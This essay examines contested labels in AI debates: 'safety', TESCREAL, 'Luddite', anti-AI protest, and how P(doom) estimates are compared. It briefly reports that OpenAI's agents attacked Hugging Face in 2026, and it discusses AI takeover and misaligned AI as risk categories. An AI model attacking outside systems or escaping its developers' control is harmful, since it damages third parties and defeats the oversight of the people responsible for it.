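Using "safety" broadly causes quarrels within the field and makes the word less meaningful. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also taking on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. The vagueness also makes it easier for companies to engage in "safetywashing", or presenting general improvements in their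 models as progress on safety.

### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced "TESCREAL", pronounced "tess-cree-all", in 2023, and the journal First Monday published their paper on it the following year. The acronym stands for seven things:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with new senses or indefinitely long lives. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
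- Extropianism is the belief that people should settle space and create, or become, minds very unlike present human ones. Its followers formed a community in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that it would be a good thing and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to humans merging with technology. Brennan considers it nearly a synonym for extropianism.
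- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, not the older philosophical doctrine.
- Effective altruism grew up alongside rationalism and takes a similar approach to ethics and charity.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

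Torres told Religion News Service that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share a faith that AI can save humanity by helping it re-engineer itself and colonise the universe. Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it, became a transhumanist and then left that movement too. Torres sees immortality, paradise, a final judgment and even resurrection in both Christianity and transhumanism. The transhumanist version of resurrection is for people who have their bodies frozen.

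The TESCREAL label changes who the opponents are. Newspaper accounts that pit doomers against accelerationists barely mention AI ethics researchers. Torres treats doomers and accelerationists as one family, whose disputes "can be vicious", and sees the real opposition as coming from outside it. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres's 2023 introduction to the term in Truthdig, called these groups "boosters and doomers".

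There is some truth to the history. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Effective altruists were among Anthropic's early backers and in its founders' social circle. Old transhumanist mailing lists are a better source on why these companies exist than a machine learning textbook.

The eugenic ancestry is weaker evidence against TESCREAL ideas, because an idea's origin may explain why people took it up but doesn't show that it is wrong. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem e/acc's founders borrowed, was also a eugenicist, and the theorem still holds. Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the ancestry. They want researchers to work on systems for well-defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols, instead of a system that is supposed to do everything. A safety engineer could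 agree without knowing anything about TESCREAL, because engineers judge whether a system is safe for a stated purpose.

### Brennan's reply

Brennan, a rationalist, admits that "TESCREAL" can help a confused outsider see what people who disagree have in common. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen agree on little, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon be very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share beliefs that a medieval peasant would notice, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

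But people can share the premises of a conversation without holding the same beliefs. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI and care nothing for transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he had never met a cosmist, even though he was supposedly great friends with them.

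Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers in these circles have asked whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant cases like this, and that these philosophers mostly treat this one as a paradox to escape. People in the movement call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument before it leads somewhere monstrous. Brennan concedes that nobody can give a principled account of where to stop, so Torres can still fairly ask what a more literal-minded believer might do.

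Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years, not on what they believe about future generations.

Globaia partly answers the main complaint in its digest of Gebru and Torres's paper. It says the paper's claim is about the ideologies that drive the race for AGI, and that not everyone associated with them believes all of the views. This defends the paper better than it defends the noun "TESCREAList", which Gebru and Torres have used for people who seem to endorse any of the seven ideologies.

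Torres answered doubters more directly in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this*, with an imaginary argument about what should happen after a superintelligence arrives. One character wants people to upload their minds and join the AI in conquering the universe. Another says it doesn't matter whether humanity survives in digital form. They disagree fiercely, but neither values a future in which people go on living as they do now. The example works for these invented characters but may not describe real people. One reader guessed that under 20% of technology companies' employees were transhumanists.

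Brennan told Religion News Service that it was dishonest to group Andreessen with the rationalists, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while the rationalists expect it to either kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan also objected to Torres calling Yudkowsky "pro-extinction". That dispute depends on whether a digital copy of a person would still be that person, and so whether uploading everybody would save them or kill them.

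Some people who might have been expected to like the TESCREAL label have criticized it. Lazar, who had argued alongside Nelson for the broad meaning of "safety", called it "highly polemical" and said it ignored much of the history of AI. He also accused Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagreed with them. Torres replied that polemic was "in the eye of the beholder" and that the movement was dangerous enough to justify being upset.

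### Who uses "TESCREAL"

Few people seem to call themselves TESCREALists in earnest, though some do so as a joke. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while in 2023, alongside "cyberpunk activist". A commenter on Torres's reply to sceptics mentioned a Twitter group who call themselves "LGBTESCREAL" and described this as a "reclaimed pejorative".

The term TESCREAL has spread further among opponents of the technology industry. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, introduced TESCREAL to readers of the Catholic magazine Crisis as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, used the term to argue that warnings of a rogue AI conceal the reactionary aims of the people who give them.

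The acronym TESCREAL puts off some sympathetic readers. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) reports hearing this from colleagues in civil society and is happy to use other terms, such as the physicist Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation" and the writer Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset". Maréchal prefers "the AI cult", which is easier to say but loses the acronym's one advantage, that readers can look up the seven parts and check whether a given person believes them. LeCun and Weiss-Blatt had already used more or less the same label for the doomers, and Maréchal also applies it to Elon Musk and the investors.

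### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The ethics side's most common charge is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. An editorial in Nature made it in 2023, and many others did after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Lennard (2026) repeated it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, days after Altman, Amodei and Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, such talk is "a highly convenient way" for them to avoid the harms already known, and that it came just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

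But the convenience of the warnings is weak evidence that they had an effect. They also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, which explains their timing at least as well. In November, Duran asked in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026) whether the apocalyptic story was a "massive marketing scheme", but also reported that voters in that week's midterm elections had dealt Silicon Valley "a crushing blow". If so, two months of alarm about extinction had not made voters forget their other grievances.

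Häggström points out that whether talk of extinction distracts from other dangers of AI depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose the public spends 100 hours on the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on the others. If the time spent on extinction rises to 60 hours and the total stays the same, the others get only 40. But if alarm about extinction makes people take AI more seriously and the total grows to 150, the others get 90, more than before. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

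Häggström cites two early attempts to find out how warnings about AI risk affect support for AI ethics. Grunewald found that several measures of attention to AI ethics, and of resources for it, rose substantially between the publicity about extinction in the spring of 2023 and the end of that year. The warnings may not have caused the rise, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing attention to everything about AI at the time. Friedrich avoided this problem by running an experiment, and found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on AI ethics.

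The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi carried out the largest test, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Immediate harms also worried people much more than existential ones to begin with.

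This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But participants could say they were very concerned about every risk listed, while governments have limited money and time to address them. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't use that time to discuss wrongful arrests, even if he is still worried about them. The experiments also tested only the effect of a few headlines on members of the public, so the results may not hold for years of coverage or for legislators and editors.

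There is less evidence about money and lawmakers' time, and it is mixed. The effective altruists who fund much of the work on AI safety would probably have spent the money on pandemics or malaria otherwise, not on biased software. Britain called its 2023 summit largely because of the extreme risks, and the resulting declaration was the one Tasioulas thought covered too much. But when Britain narrowed its institute's remit in 2025, it dropped bias.

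### The safety side's view, and signs of a truce

Häggström found that the demands for the other side to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected both sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about the work AI ethicists do, only about being told to stop talking. Apart from an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky, the closest thing he could find to such a demand from the safety side was Geoffrey Hinton's opinion that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than discrimination. Hinton also wanted people to confront discrimination urgently.

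This asymmetry may be partly because the safety side was winning. By 2023 prime ministers and company heads were repeating its warnings, so it didn't need to ask for attention.

Häggström thinks the quarrel depends on whether the existential risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as Whittaker says, then money spent on it is wasted, and if it is real, silencing the people who work on it would be reckless. He argues that it is real and complains that AI ethicists rarely say what is wrong with the argument. He then looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss it anyway. That is risky when his evidence is a few quotations and a panel debate, and it resembles what he objects to. Gebru and Torres likewise attribute their opponents' beliefs to eugenics, and critics of "safetyism" attribute them to anxiety.

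He also wants people to stop calling the two fields "near-term" and "long-term", because by 2024 many experts expected the decisive developments within the decade. This point has been stronger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because loss of control is now among the harms that have begun to happen.

There were a few signs of a truce in 2026. Ethicists and safetyists both signed the November statement against Anthropic, and Brian Merchant saw a use for the fear of extinction, even though he had complained about "doom marketing". But the essays by Lennard, Maréchal and Wallens that autumn show that many on the ethics side did not want to make peace. A common opponent seems to have brought some people together without changing the labels they use for each other.

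Torres is closer to the doomers than the name "TESCREAL" suggests. They told Religion News Service that even in the best case the race to AGI ends with our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and Brennan notes that Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for wanting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, but Brennan doesn't see how Torres's own moratorium could be enforced without a similar threat.

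## "Luddite"

The original Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, chose their own name. They claimed to follow Ned Ludd, a youth who had supposedly smashed two knitting machines near Leicester in 1779. Nobody has found good evidence for the story, but people in the area used to joke that "Ned Ludd did it" whenever someone sabotaged a machine. The workers made him their imaginary general and signed threatening letters in his name.

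### What the Luddites broke

The first Luddites knitted stockings in Nottinghamshire on hand-operated frames, a kind of machine their trade had used for about two hundred years. According to Binfield (2004), who edited a collection of the Luddites' writings, they were angry that their employers, the hosiers, were using wide frames to make cheap material to cut up and sew into shoddy stockings. The hosiers were also hiring people who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Meanwhile, food was expensive, and the war with France had closed many export markets.

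The knitters began fairly gently, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. In February 1811 some of them disabled frames in the village of Arnold by taking out the wires, which they left in churches as leverage. The hosiers didn't give in, and on the night of 11 March the knitters broke about 60 frames. That November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One of the attackers died of a gunshot, but the rest got in and destroyed the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone.

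Early in 1812 the movement spread north. In Yorkshire it attracted croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which could do the job with less skill. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds broke power looms, often while also rioting about food prices. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government deployed 12,000 troops, many more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in the Peninsula in 1808, according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952). After two Luddites died attacking a Yorkshire mill, others murdered the owner of a different one. The movement had mostly collapsed by 1813, though frame-breaking returned in places until 1816.

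Hobsbawm partly blames historians for the Luddites' reputation. Middle-class economists of the nineteenth century thought workers had to learn not to fight economic truth, and later socialists preferred peaceful negotiation, so both portrayed the machine-breakers as lashing out blindly. Hobsbawm found a respected history from 1950 that still called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied" revolt. In 1959 the novelist C. P. Snow applied the word to people who had not broken any machines, calling literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". The word has since become weaker as well as broader. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* observes that it can now mean someone who forgets to unmute themselves on a video call.

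### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea. In its list of nominees, ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites had given up sledgehammers for "something much more powerful: bad ideas". "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won the public vote with 27%. ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking when it announced the result in January 2016. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* reports that the previous year's award went to American states that stopped Musk's car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers.

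ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, admitted that neither man was personally a Luddite. He complained that they had encouraged a "neo-Luddite impulse" in other people, and that frightened politicians might cut funding for AI research.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark had already replied to the nomination in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). ITIF's report had also criticised Bill Gates, and Russell and Tegmark pointed out that Alan Turing, the father of computer science, had raised the same concern about superhuman AI. If these people were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said they wanted AI research to continue, not slow down, and that investment in it had grown while people debated the dangers. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reported that the journal Nature later took their side in an editorial.

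The award labeled Hawking and Musk Luddites, though they had very little in common with the original ones. The stocking knitters objected to machines that were already lowering their pay, while the "alarmists" worried about machines that nobody had built, and their own jobs were not at stake. Another nomination came much closer to the original meaning because it went to governments that had sided with taxi drivers trying to protect their trade from ride-sharing apps.

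Russell and Tegmark would find it harder to give the same answer today, because Russell and Musk both signed the 2023 pause letter from Tegmark's institute. All three have now asked for at least some AI research to slow down, which makes them decels to their opponents but hardly makes them Luddites.

### People who call themselves Luddites

People began to reclaim "Luddite" well before the current argument about AI. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who once smashed a computer on stage, published *Rebels Against the Future*, a history that Binfield says treats Luddism as a general resistance to technology. Sale willingly accepted the usual meaning of the word and defended the people it described.

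People who have reclaimed the word more recently say its usual meaning is wrong. According to 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, Brian Merchant became curious about who the Luddites were after noticing that people accused him of being one whenever he criticised technology companies. In his 2023 book, also called *Blood in the Machine*, he argues that they were skilled technicians who welcomed machines that helped them do their jobs. They opposed factory owners' use of machines to take away their livelihoods, and smashing things was a tactic rather than their aim. Merchant, who now calls himself a Luddite, says in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) that Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves".

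Jathan Sadowski, who studies technology at Monash University, had made a similar case in a 2021 essay called "I'm a Luddite. You should be one too". His 2025 book *The Mechanic and the Luddite* recommends being both a mechanic, who understands how a machine works, and a Luddite, who understands whose purposes it serves. The political scientist Dave Karpf adds that portraying the Luddites as cranks suits the technology industry because it fits a story in which every innovation is good (Karpf, *We should all be Luddites now*).

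The Luddite Club uses the name differently. It began as a group of Brooklyn teenagers who gave up their smartphones and met in a park to read and draw. The New York Times wrote about them in December 2022, and they later started chapters elsewhere. They disliked what phones and social media did to their attention. No employer had forced the phones on them, and they weren't bargaining with anyone. They probably fit Sale's idea of a Luddite better than Merchant's definition.

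"Luddite" has been easier to reclaim than "doomer", perhaps because it comes with a history. Someone who accepts the name can point to hungry weavers and an unjust law, and say that the insult depends on a mistake about the past.

### What the historians say

Historians mostly agree with Merchant about Nottinghamshire. The knitters did not object to knitting frames themselves, which they used every day. Hobsbawm described machine-breaking of this kind as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across many villages couldn't easily organise a strike, and they had no savings to live on during one. Breaking the frames guaranteed that work would stop and that nobody could be tempted to go back early. Hobsbawm also found an earlier case, in Lancashire in 1778–80, in which a crowd spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only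 for factories.

The Yorkshire croppers are harder to fit into Merchant's account, because the shearing frame did the work that made them valuable. Around Leeds they broke many frames and frightened owners into disabling others, until most outside the largest mills were out of use. Better wages for operating the frames wouldn't have helped a cropper whose skill nobody needed. Hobsbawm replies that such workers cared about their jobs, standard of living and dignity, not about technical progress in the abstract. This is surely true, but it is true of almost anyone who has opposed a labour-saving machine. In Yorkshire, then, there was little practical difference between opposing the machine and opposing the terms on which employers introduced it.

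Modern admirers may also have less sympathy for some of the Luddites' demands. The knitters wanted to keep out unapprenticed workers, and Griffin reports that they eventually destroyed some standard frames because women were operating them or because wages were too low. They were defending a skilled and largely male trade against cheaper competitors as well as their employers.

The Luddites' contemporaries disagreed about machinery too. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites that employers who saved on labour would spend the money on wages elsewhere, much as people now argue that AI will create new jobs. By 1831 he had changed his mind, at least about threshing machines.

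Binfield objects to "Luddite" both as an insult and as a reclaimed label. He thinks anyone who uses the word outside its historical setting shows ignorance of the conditions that produced it. This seems too strict, because people can learn from a comparison without believing that two situations are identical. But he is right that machines were only one cause of the Luddite attacks. Trade barriers and food prices mattered at least as much, and the attacks died down partly because both eased.

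### The "anti-AI" camp

By 2026, there was much more opposition to AI that people could call Luddite. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists San Francisco, New York state and Thailand among the places that had temporarily halted data centre construction. Students booed speakers who mentioned AI at graduation ceremonies. Some activists used methods closer to those of the Luddites, throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalising Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

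In September 2026 a newsletter on Chinese technology described Americans' resistance to data centres as a new "Luddite movement" (Zhou, 2026, *Why Is the AI-Era "Luddite Movement" Happening in America?*). Zhou put the term in quotation marks and took the complaints about jobs and the distribution of benefits seriously. The comparison works best for the protesters' bargaining position, since the Nottinghamshire knitters also sought leverage, in their case by smashing machines with hammers. Garimella (2026) argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that ordinary people now control something technology companies need, because data centres require land and local permits.

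The grievances are less alike, since few people who live near a data centre are afraid that it will do their job. At a protest in Michigan in July, one sign read "Water is Life" (Lim, 2026, *AI backlash*). Garimella thinks the facts mostly favour the industry, since data centres had not raised electricity bills up to 2024 and had lowered them in some places. Garimella does not conclude that the protesters are Luddites in the insulting sense, because residents can be wrong about the bills and still see that the building provides few local jobs and that most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

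"Anti-AI" is the more common name for all this opposition, and it covers people with very different aims. The British think tank IPPR warned in April of a "growing anti-AI coalition" that included people worried about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety, as well as QuitGPT, a campaign urging users to abandon ChatGPT. These groups have rarely worked together, so "coalition" overstates how organised they are. Others use "anti-AI" with hostility. *Dream machine* (2026) accuses the "anti-AI movement" in the arts of hiding "a desperate defence of professional status" behind talk of theft and the human soul. The Luddites openly defended their professional status too. Illustrators may have a selfish reason to complain about theft, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

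A British survey suggests that few people belong neatly to an anti-AI camp. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), based on a June 2026 poll of 2,055 adults, found that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, including some who felt positive about it. The share who saw more risks than benefits had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. The most common reason for limiting use was privacy and security, at 29%, while 22% preferred to keep working as they already did, a reason closer to the usual meaning of "Luddite".

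Other results don't fit the stereotype of people who fear what they don't understand. Generation Z used AI more regularly than older people, but was more likely to limit its use and to think the risks outweighed the benefits. The public also didn't dislike machines in general, since 51% felt positive about wind turbines and only 29% about AI. Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the report, said opinion was not split into "pro" and "anti", because many people held both views at once.

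The survey also gives some support to Merchant's idea that resistance is about the terms on which technology is introduced. Seventy per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) connects this with resentment at having no say in how companies shape the technology. But the survey asked about exposure to AI, not about who should own or control it, so this explanation is partly Devlin's own.

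### Protesting "AI" as one thing

Luccioni and LaCroix share many of the protesters' complaints but think that protesting against "AI" helps the companies. The word can refer to a chatbot, a small program that detects tumours, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built, and what is true of one may be false of the others. People who write slogans against "AI" treat all of these as a single thing, often with a will of its own. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that companies want the public to think of AI this way because it makes their products seem powerful and inevitable.

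Luccioni and LaCroix's best example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that people would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the programs most useful to climate scientists are usually small predictive models. The new data centres mainly serve large language models, which use far more energy and have done little for the climate so far. By calling both "AI", Huang can use the small models' usefulness to excuse the large models' energy use.

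They also think the word helps companies avoid blame. Like Richard Seymour, they object to the talk of "rogue" AI that followed the attack on Hugging Face, but their reason is that it drew attention away from OpenAI's own security failures. OpenAI could be at fault for those failures even if its agents did something it never intended.

Luccioni and LaCroix have less evidence for their claim that protests strengthen the hype. They don't measure whether a protest makes anyone think more highly of AI or pay more for a company's shares, and a halt to construction hurts the companies. Protesters who use a vague slogan like "Fuck AI" can still have a clear target, such as a particular data centre they want to stop. One of the paper's examples of confusion is graffiti at Mila that read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS", which named a clear target even though the vandals wrote it on the wrong building.

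The paper recommends specifying which system one means, applying existing negligence and consumer protection laws, and writing new laws for particular uses, such as the British ban on models that generate images of child sexual abuse. The knitters at Bulwell also distinguished between machines, breaking the wide frames and leaving the others intact.

### Why doomers refuse the name

Many doomers reject "Luddite" because they like most other technology. Some, such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, even look forward to superintelligence if someone can make it safe. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, notes that the group considers a plan to shut AI down but calls it unrealistic. It prefers to move slowly and build a superintelligence around 2040, once people know how to control it. Wennerberg contrasts the group with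 Gregory Conti, a conservative writer who would treat AI like human cloning, as something people can do but don't.

Merchant's more flattering definition doesn't fit most doomers either. Knitters might have stopped objecting to the wide frames if they had owned them and shared the profits, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as dangerous even if workers owned it. Fernando Borretti's fear for people whose labour nobody needs is a partial exception, since a Luddite could easily have shared it.

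The data-centre protesters are not eager to be associated with the doomers, either. At a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of technology, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why the activists who fear extinction seemed so disconnected from the people protesting against data centres.

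## What the labels hide about risk estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for a wider set of disasters within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95%, with no date. "Doomer" can refer to all three, and in its loosest sense also to people who think extinction is unlikely but worth some effort to prevent.

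### Thirteen estimates

Rob Bensinger's scale, one of the proposed replacements for "doomer", gives each range of P(doom) its own name. Someone below 2% is an "AGI risk fractionalist", someone at 2–20% is "AGI-wary", someone at 20–80% is "AGI-alarmed", and someone above 80% is "AGI-grim". Thirteen people's public estimates, in alphabetical order, fall into these bands:

| Person | Estimate | Given or reported | Time span | Event | Bensinger's band |
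|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | October 2026 | None | Any doom that AI helps to cause, depending on the definition | Wary to alarmed |
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | 2023 and later | None | Human extinction | Alarmed |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | None | Things go "really, really badly" | Alarmed |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | None | A catastrophe, including one that people cause with AI | Wary or alarmed |
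| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% | December 2023 | None | Doom, undefined | Fractionalist |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | November 2026 | None | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Alarmed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | 2026 | None | Doom, undefined | Wary |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | September 2026 | 10 years | AI kills all humans | Wary or higher |
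| Geoffrey Irving, computer scientist | 50% | October 2026 | None | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence | Alarmed |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | None | AI wipes out humanity | Fractionalist |
| Buck Shlegeris | About 20% | November 2026 | 1 year | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Wary or alarmed |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | Undated | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | Grim |
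| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | None | Human extinction | Grim |

The numbers are a poor way to rank these people because they cover different outcomes and time spans. Shlegeris's 20% was for something much less final than Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction. In the post that Wennerberg quotes, Shlegeris counted "collateral damage" such as a major war, which many people would survive. His estimate was also for a single year, while Hubinger's was for a decade. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would mean about 1% a year, and Shlegeris's would add up to about 89% over a decade. But Shlegeris didn't say that the risk would stay so high, and he may expect it to fall if people get through the first year.

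Irving's and Christiano's figures are also conditional, so their overall estimates may be lower. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, for example, moves from grim to alarmed when he includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence.

Sometimes one person gives several estimates. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at about 20%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, quotes Hinton as calling 10% within 20 years "a reasonable number" and as saying that he thought the risk was more than 50%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression, and that he lowers it to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions.

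Bengio derived his 20% estimate from other probabilities. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level within a decade, and thought it more than 50% likely that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying the two gives over 25%, so he presumably included something else that lowered the result.

Estimates of different events can be compared if one event includes the other. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Anything that killed everyone by 2036 would also have killed a billion people by 2050. Hubinger's estimate for a billion deaths by 2050 must therefore be above 10% too, so he and the forecasters really do disagree.

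### What happens to the numbers

The details that make an estimate meaningful easily get lost when other people repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later describes it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes Shlegeris's sentence about the coming year to Christiano. Five days earlier, Wennerberg had attributed it to Shlegeris, so Wilkins probably mixed the two men up.

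Shendruk has a more basic objection, that P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", not based on any records. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI experts and skilled forecasters, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In nearly every group the answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk thinks that averaging them only combines many baseless numbers into another baseless number.

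That is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement, but the number is still more informative about Hubinger than a label would be. In the 2022 exercise, specialists in existential risk were the most worried group, with a median answer of 4.75%. The typical specialist was therefore only "AGI-wary", which few readers would guess from the word "doomer".

Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the company might not have anticipated laptops. P(doom) has the same weakness, since it doesn't show whether someone fears a runaway superintelligence or a terrorist with a chatbot.

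### Probability, policy and mood

People who call someone a doomer usually imply that the person expects catastrophe, wants to stop AI and feels hopeless, but a person can do any one of these without the others.

Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks governments could enforce a worldwide halt that would cut the risk to 2%, so she campaigns for it. The other thinks only the careful companies would obey, which would let the careless ones take the lead and raise the risk to 12%. He goes to work at an AI laboratory, hoping better alignment methods will bring the risk down to 8%. Both are doing what they think will reduce the danger most, but they disagree about how governments and companies behave. They may also disagree about values. She might think no benefit could justify a 10% risk, while he might give more weight to the diseases AI could cure.

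Hubinger and Jacob Coxon somewhat resemble this pair. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reports that he has floated a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. Hubinger backed Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic. Coxon isn't known for a particular risk estimate, though, so he may simply think the risk is higher than Hubinger does.

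People with different estimates can also support the same policy. Ronacher (2026), a programmer, noticed in *P(doom)* that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all come out in favor of slower development at about the same time. Shendruk lists Amodei at 10–25% and Musk at 10–30%, but gives only "more than 0%" for Altman, which could mean almost any estimate. Ronacher agreed with the observations in Amodei's essay and shared many of his concerns, but felt "in strong opposition" to it.

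Someone's actions may reveal little about their estimate of the risk. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its advisory panel, despite being less concerned than Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it. He also points out that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average, since there are more than eight billion people. This reasoning doesn't require a high P(doom). It would work for someone whose estimate is 1%, though not for LeCun, who thinks the risk is below 0.1%.

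Wilkins is less willing to separate beliefs from actions. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has called the risk a "coin flip", and Wilkins asks why people who believe such things aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls". But Christiano's estimate was for building AI as quickly as possible, and a board member can argue for going slower. Wilkins's question is still fair to ask anyone who stays at an AI company. Someone who says "I can do more good on the inside" may be sincere, or may just like the job.

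A person's mood is also a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger had announced possible extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid", and Harford wondered whether his exclamation mark was what alarmed people. Shlegeris, by contrast, carefully qualified his warning. Wennerberg said that most people would go out of their minds if they expected a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, and found the Stop AI protesters easier to believe because they seemed "a little bit mad". But people who deal with danger at work often learn to discuss it calmly. If a surgeon says in an even voice that one in ten people die during an operation, the patient would be wrong to conclude that the surgeon doesn't believe it.

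Wennerberg also suggests that safety researchers secretly enjoy the thought of an apocalypse. The evidence is mostly the tone of their writing, which could equally come from habit or from wanting readers to take them seriously.

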